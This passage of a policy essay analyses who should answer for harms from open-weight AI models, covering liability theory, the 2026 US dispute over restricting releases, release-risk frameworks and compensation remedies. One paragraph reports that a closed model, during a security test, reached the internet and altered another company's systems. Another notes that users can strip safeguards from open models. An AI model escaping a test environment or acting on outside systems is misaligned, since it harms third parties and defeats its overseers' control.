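The first premise usually holds for companies, which sign contracts and keep records. It is weaker for modified copies, whose makers may be anonymous.

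Control is often a matter of degree, but the second premise treats it as something a party either has or lacks. The chat model's developer couldn't stop the man who attacked the hospital from using his copy, but months earlier it had decided what the model would learn, which affected what his copy could do.

The law sometimes makes people pay for choices they didn't make. Employers, for example, pay for many of their employees' mistakes, even if they chose and supervised the employees carefully. Responsibility can therefore mean either fault or a duty to pay, and control is a better guide to who is at fault than to who should pay.

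The third premise causes the most trouble, because it assumes that victims can find the party in control and that this party has money.

### Releasing the weights is also a choice

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of every copy, but it does control the decision to publish. If responsibility follows control, the developer should answer for that decision, including its foreseeable results. Someone who lights a bonfire on a dry, windy day can't control how it spreads, but few people would accept that as an excuse. The comparison isn't exact, since a fire spreads by itself, while the attack on the hospital required another person to commit a crime. Still, a developer that chooses to give up control remains responsible for what was predictable at the time.

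Buytaert calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release, because publication may be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control. His reply is that developers should have duties to test their models and should answer for the decision to release them, but that governments should normally let them publish. A government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

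- Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people can already use?
- Would blocking it meaningfully reduce the danger, and not just shift access to another country or distribution channel?

He uses "catastrophic harm" to mean mass casualties or something comparable, which excludes ordinary fraud and abuse. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached this point, though he thought one eventually would.

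It is hard for one country to answer yes to the second question. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most capable open-weight models are Chinese. If the American government blocked a dangerous American model, people could often download a Chinese one of similar ability. The test could therefore justify blocking a model that was well ahead of all other open models, or a joint decision by several governments to block one, but not much else.

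Requiring clear evidence also favours release, because before publication the developer holds most of the evidence about what its model can do and usually wants to publish. A government can meet Buytaert's standard only if the developer has to run serious tests and hand over the results.

A government that wrongly delays a release can allow it three months later, but it can't recall a model that it wrongly let through. That is a good reason to require less evidence for a short delay than for a permanent block, a distinction missing from Buytaert's test.

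### When the person in control can't pay

Suppose someone uses a model at home to cause $10 million of damage. They own $50,000, and investigators identify one such person in ten. The average payment is then

0.1 × $50,000 = $5,000,

or 5 cents for every $100 of harm. A precaution that made the damage one percentage point less likely would be worth $100,000 to the victims but only $50 to the user. Liability on these terms barely deters anyone and compensates hardly anyone.

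Economists call a person who can't pay the full amount they owe *judgment-proof*. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled how such people behave. In the model, a person chooses a level of care that costs them *x*. More care lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), which would cause a loss *L*. The best level of care for society minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*.

Someone with assets *y* can't lose more than *y*. If they are strictly liable and neither seek nor avoid risk, they minimise

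*x* + *p*(*x*)*y*

instead. When *y* is smaller than *L*, they take too little care, and if they have very little money they take none. They may also take up risky activities that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm.

Shavell found that negligence works better than strict liability when whoever causes the harm can't pay for all of it, because a person who takes proper care owes nothing. Suppose a company with $1 million in assets runs a system that has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million loss. An $80,000 precaution would halve that chance and prevent $500,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the company would skip the precaution because it would only lower its expected payment from $100,000 to $50,000. The company would take the precaution under negligence, since it would then owe nothing and save the full $100,000.

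Neither rule has much effect on the home user in the first example. They have the same 10% chance of causing the damage, so their expected payment is $500, and they have no financial reason to spend more than that on a precaution.

Some people who cause harm are never caught, and others are caught but can't pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that economists have often treated these two separate problems as one. The table shows the expected payment for $10 million of harm if a government solved one problem, both or neither.

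| | User owns $50,000 | User can pay in full |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigators identify one in ten | $5,000 | $1 million |
| Investigators identify everyone | $50,000 | $10 million |

Even if every offender were identified, victims would recover only half of one per cent of the loss. Identity checks therefore can't solve the compensation problem, however much they reduce privacy. Shavell also includes criminal penalties among his remedies, and prison can deter people who have no money, but police still have to find the offender.

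The third premise therefore fails for many people who run models at home. Buytaert's principle can still identify who did wrong, but victims may get nothing from that person.

### The party that can prevent the harm most cheaply

Another approach considers the cost of preventing harm. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi treated the main purpose of accident law as reducing the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way to do this is to hold the *cheapest cost avoider* legally responsible, meaning the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (2005), Posner thinks this simplification deserved its influence, but he criticises Calabresi for dismissing the negligence system without studying how it worked in practice.

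The accountancy firm could probably have prevented the client's wrong tax answer more easily than anyone else, since it employs people who know the rule. The private person could have checked the tax office's website.

The hospital's attacker could have prevented the harm most cheaply, by not attacking, but the threat of a lawsuit hardly affects him. Among the parties it does affect, which one could prevent the harm most cheaply depends on the type of attack. If the attack had been biological, the developer might have been that party, since filtering the training data costs little. Removing knowledge of computer security from the model would probably do more damage, because programmers need it to protect their own systems. The hospital may have been able to prevent the injury more cheaply by installing updates and keeping backups.

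This test can justify a duty for a party that doesn't control the misuse but can still make it less dangerous at little cost. But courts may find it hard to apply. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's *Least-Cost Avoidance* considers accidents that either of two parties could prevent when neither knows the other's costs. Neither can predict whom a court will hold liable, and care by one makes liability less likely for both, so both take too little care.

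The developer and the accountancy firm could each easily leave the testing to the other. Rules set in advance would help. They could require the developer to test the original model for dangerous abilities and the firm to test its own copy on tax questions.

Buytaert also wants such rules and compares them to road safety. Carmakers must meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. These rules are useful even when the driver has no money, because they apply before the accident.

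### What developer liability could cost

Developers are easier to find than users and usually richer, but making them pay for all the harm people do with their models could prevent releases that would benefit society. A developer that gives its weights away receives only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a release would bring the developer $5 million in new business, bring everybody else $200 million, and cause $20 million of expected harm. Society would gain from the release, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $15 million, so it would keep the weights private.

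Some of the losses would be hard to replace. People would have fewer private ways to ask about sensitive matters. Tse and colleagues point out that some research into how models work internally requires direct access to the weights, and that communities can adapt open models to languages that commercial developers neglect. The Journal of Democracy essay *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* defends open models as a tool for activists under authoritarian governments, who have particular reason to avoid a service that could report or disconnect them.

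Holding developers liable could reduce competition, since a large company can afford lawyers and insurance that a university or a start-up can't. Liability would also affect American and European developers more than Chinese ones, because an American victim would find it harder to collect money from a company in Beijing. Some of the harm would then continue through foreign models, while the domestic alternatives disappeared.

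These are strong arguments against making developers strictly liable for everything users do. They are weaker against negligence, under which a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing. That developer might still have to pay lawyers and wait years for a court to decide what was reasonable. The uncertainty could discourage some releases, but clear testing standards would reduce it.

Developers can also be judgment-proof. Shavell gives the example of a power company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. For a disaster on that scale, the threat of a lawsuit may be too weak to influence even a large AI company, which strengthens the case for safety rules that apply before release.

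### The 2026 dispute over restricting releases

In the summer of 2026, American politicians and companies argued about whether to restrict open-weight models in advance. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July (Stout, *Open Models, Closed Minds*, 2026). Six days later, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, said the resulting rules could protect the largest companies from competition in the name of safety.

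Uren reported that the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. Beijing was apparently considering its own export limits that would cover open-weight models.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies responded on 24 July with a public letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed it. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI had signed over the first weekend and that Anthropic had not. OpenAI's worry about the most powerful open models is compatible with its opposition to broad restrictions.

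The signatories accept that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue against prohibition. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. Closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and relying on a few of them would make each failure more serious. The signatories want the government to expand access to computing power and avoid premature restrictions.

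Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do little for safety, because those likely to misuse a model are mostly not legitimate American businesses.

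Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with exemptions for less capable ones. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and whether a model behaves as its developer intends. To be effective, they would have to apply worldwide, so China would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, which China also has an interest in preventing. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports and on the large-scale copying of American models through their outputs, mainly because he fears that authoritarian governments will build stronger models than the United States.

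He disagrees with the letter most clearly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. The letter's signatories have better evidence in cybersecurity, where Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to investigate the July break-in. Each side may therefore be right about a different danger, which is a reason to use separate tests for biology and cybersecurity instead of a single judgement about openness.

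Both sides also have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with free ones, while Nvidia sells chips people use to run open models and Microsoft rents out computing power.

### Whether government reviews should include open models

By August, the US government had a voluntary safety review for new AI models, but it apparently excluded open-weight ones. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) supports open models but thinks this exclusion is a mistake. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, the closed version 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. It would be odd to require less testing for version 1.2 when more people could copy it.

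A common objection is that such a review would be pointless because users can remove the safeguards. Reviewers can address this by running worst-case tests, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. This is a weaker, partial answer because a company that hosts a model can monitor the fine-tuning it offers and close accounts.

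MacCarthy would also ban models that fail the review. He accepts that copies would still circulate, but points out that bans on guns and child abuse images are useful even though some people ignore them. The government could order platforms such as Hugging Face to stop offering a banned model and cloud companies to stop running it. This would work best for very large models, since people who already had a small one could keep using it at home.

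An American licensing system might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections. American courts normally require officials who license speech to decide quickly and allow prompt review by a judge. A short delay for testing would meet those requirements much more easily than an indefinite ban.

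China's policy matters at least as much, since its companies publish most of the leading open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading too much into President Xi Jinping's call in July to encourage open source. In the same speech, Xi called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and Webster thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two.

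### What developers should do before they give up control

Buytaert and Amodei both want developers to test their models, but neither says exactly which test result should stop a release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reviewed policies in the EU, the United States, China and Britain and found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. It proposes making the degree of openness depend on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

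The framework that Tse and colleagues published for Concordia AI and Z.AI in November 2026 is one of the more detailed attempts to fill this gap. It covers only open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the current frontier, so its requirements would not apply to most small models.

Tse and colleagues ask developers to set a lower danger threshold for an open model than for a closed one. A company that hosts a moderately dangerous model can monitor its users and suspend accounts, which leaves some room for error. An open release gives the model to everyone at once, including teams with as much money and skill as the developer. The developer should judge the model by what the most capable users could make it do, rather than by how it behaves on release day.

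The decision depends on four factors: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable, even for copies that someone has modified for harm. The developer can publish the weights, with documentation and a way for people to report problems.
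- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and the hosting platforms. The developer can release the model in stages, give access to selected researchers, or offer it through its own service while it evaluates the weights.
- **Red:** the risk is unacceptable, and the developer suspends or postpones the release.

Developers should also compare each model with the best closed ones. A model that surpasses them needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring, while one well below them needs only simpler checks.

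These are sensible demands for a developer that is about to lose control of its model, because they concentrate the work before publication. But the framework sets no numerical thresholds between its zones, so two developers could reach different conclusions from the same test results. It is also voluntary, and a company that wants to publish would often be judging its own model.

Tse and colleagues note that, under the fourth factor, the same model could be acceptable in a society with strong defences and unacceptable in one without them. But a developer can't publish weights only in well-defended countries, so a cautious developer would have to consider the least prepared places its model is likely to reach. That could rule out releases that would be safe almost everywhere else.

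If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, other parties have to limit the damage. Tse and colleagues also treat it as unresolved who is accountable when someone modifies an open model to cause harm.

### Remedies for harm that no reachable party answers for

Some harm will therefore remain even if developers are careful. Most of the possible remedies either prevent harm or compensate victims, but not both.

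| Remedy | Effect on harm | Effect on victims | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests and thresholds before release | Can stop the most dangerous releases | No compensation | Someone has to set the line, and foreign developers may ignore it |
| Staged release | Gives defenders time to prepare | No compensation | The protection ends when the weights are public |
| Duties on hosts and cloud companies | Makes dangerous copies harder to find and run | Compensation only if the company breaches a duty that carries liability | Direct sharing and home computers |
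| Compulsory insurance | Can reward careful companies | Pays insured claims | Insurers can't see what home users do |
| Compensation fund | Little, unless riskier companies pay more | Can pay even if nobody finds the user | Somebody else has to finance it |
| Stronger defences in society | Reduces damage from any model | Fewer victims, but no compensation | Slow and expensive |

Staged release is most useful when defenders can use the extra time. If a model is good at finding software flaws, giving it to security companies two months early lets them fix some of those flaws before attackers get the model. Two months would help far less against a biological threat that has no vaccine.

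Duties on hosts and cloud companies resemble what Shavell calls extending liability to parties who have some control over the person causing harm. These duties work only if the hosts and companies actually have that control. A cloud company can stop serving a customer, and a host can take down a file. But Tse and colleagues warn that restrictions on an original model often disappear when people upload modified copies, so a host would have to check the copies too.

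**Compulsory insurance** could in principle make people pay for the risks they create. People with too little money to pay full damages have little reason to buy it voluntarily. Shavell explains that if someone with $30,000 buys cover for a $100,000 loss, 70% of the premium pays for losses they would never have had to bear. If the law requires full cover, the premium reflects the whole expected loss, and people are more likely to avoid activities that aren't worth the risk.

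Insurance can encourage care if the insurer can observe precautions and charge careful customers less. If it can't observe them, full insurance can make people less careful, because they no longer risk even their own savings. An insurer can examine a developer's tests and training data, or the filters and staff procedures at the accountancy firm, but it can't see whether a home user has removed a model's refusals. Insurance therefore suits companies much better than private users. Policies also commonly exclude harm that customers cause on purpose.

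A government could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of money before they publish. Shavell objects that this would exclude people who could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. In his example, a chemical plant could cause millions of dollars of damage, but its expected losses are only about $100,000. A $2 million requirement would shut out an owner who could easily pay the $100,000. Similarly, a university might be unable to publish a useful model because it couldn't pay for a very unlikely disaster. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, again warns that such rules can keep out people with few assets.

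**A compensation fund** would help victims when nobody can find or collect from the user. Some American states already have funds for people injured by uninsured drivers, and Shavell reports that car insurers contribute to New Jersey's. A fund for AI harm that covered ten incidents a year like the $10 million example would need $100 million a year before administrative costs. Recovering money from the users would bring in only $50,000 of that on average.

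Somebody else would have to provide the rest of the fund's money. A charge for each download would discourage free releases, and small developers could hardly afford it. A levy on the revenue of large AI companies would be easier to collect, but it would make companies with closed models pay for harm caused with open ones. Taxpayers could finance the fund on the ground that open models benefit the whole public, though developers would then have no financial reason to be careful. A mixed system could charge large commercial developers more if they skipped the recommended tests.

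The fund would also need rules about what victims must prove. Victims of an anonymous attack may be unable to show that the attacker used AI, let alone an open-weight model. Many of them would get nothing if the fund required such proof, but without that requirement it would become general insurance against crime.

Better defences avoid that problem because they work whichever model an attacker used. Tse and colleagues mention stronger cybersecurity, public education about misinformation, and requirements for companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. A hospital with tested backups can recover from an attack even if police never learn who was behind it. These measures do little for someone whose neighbour makes a fake sexual image of them on a home PC, because the harm may be complete before anyone else knows about it.
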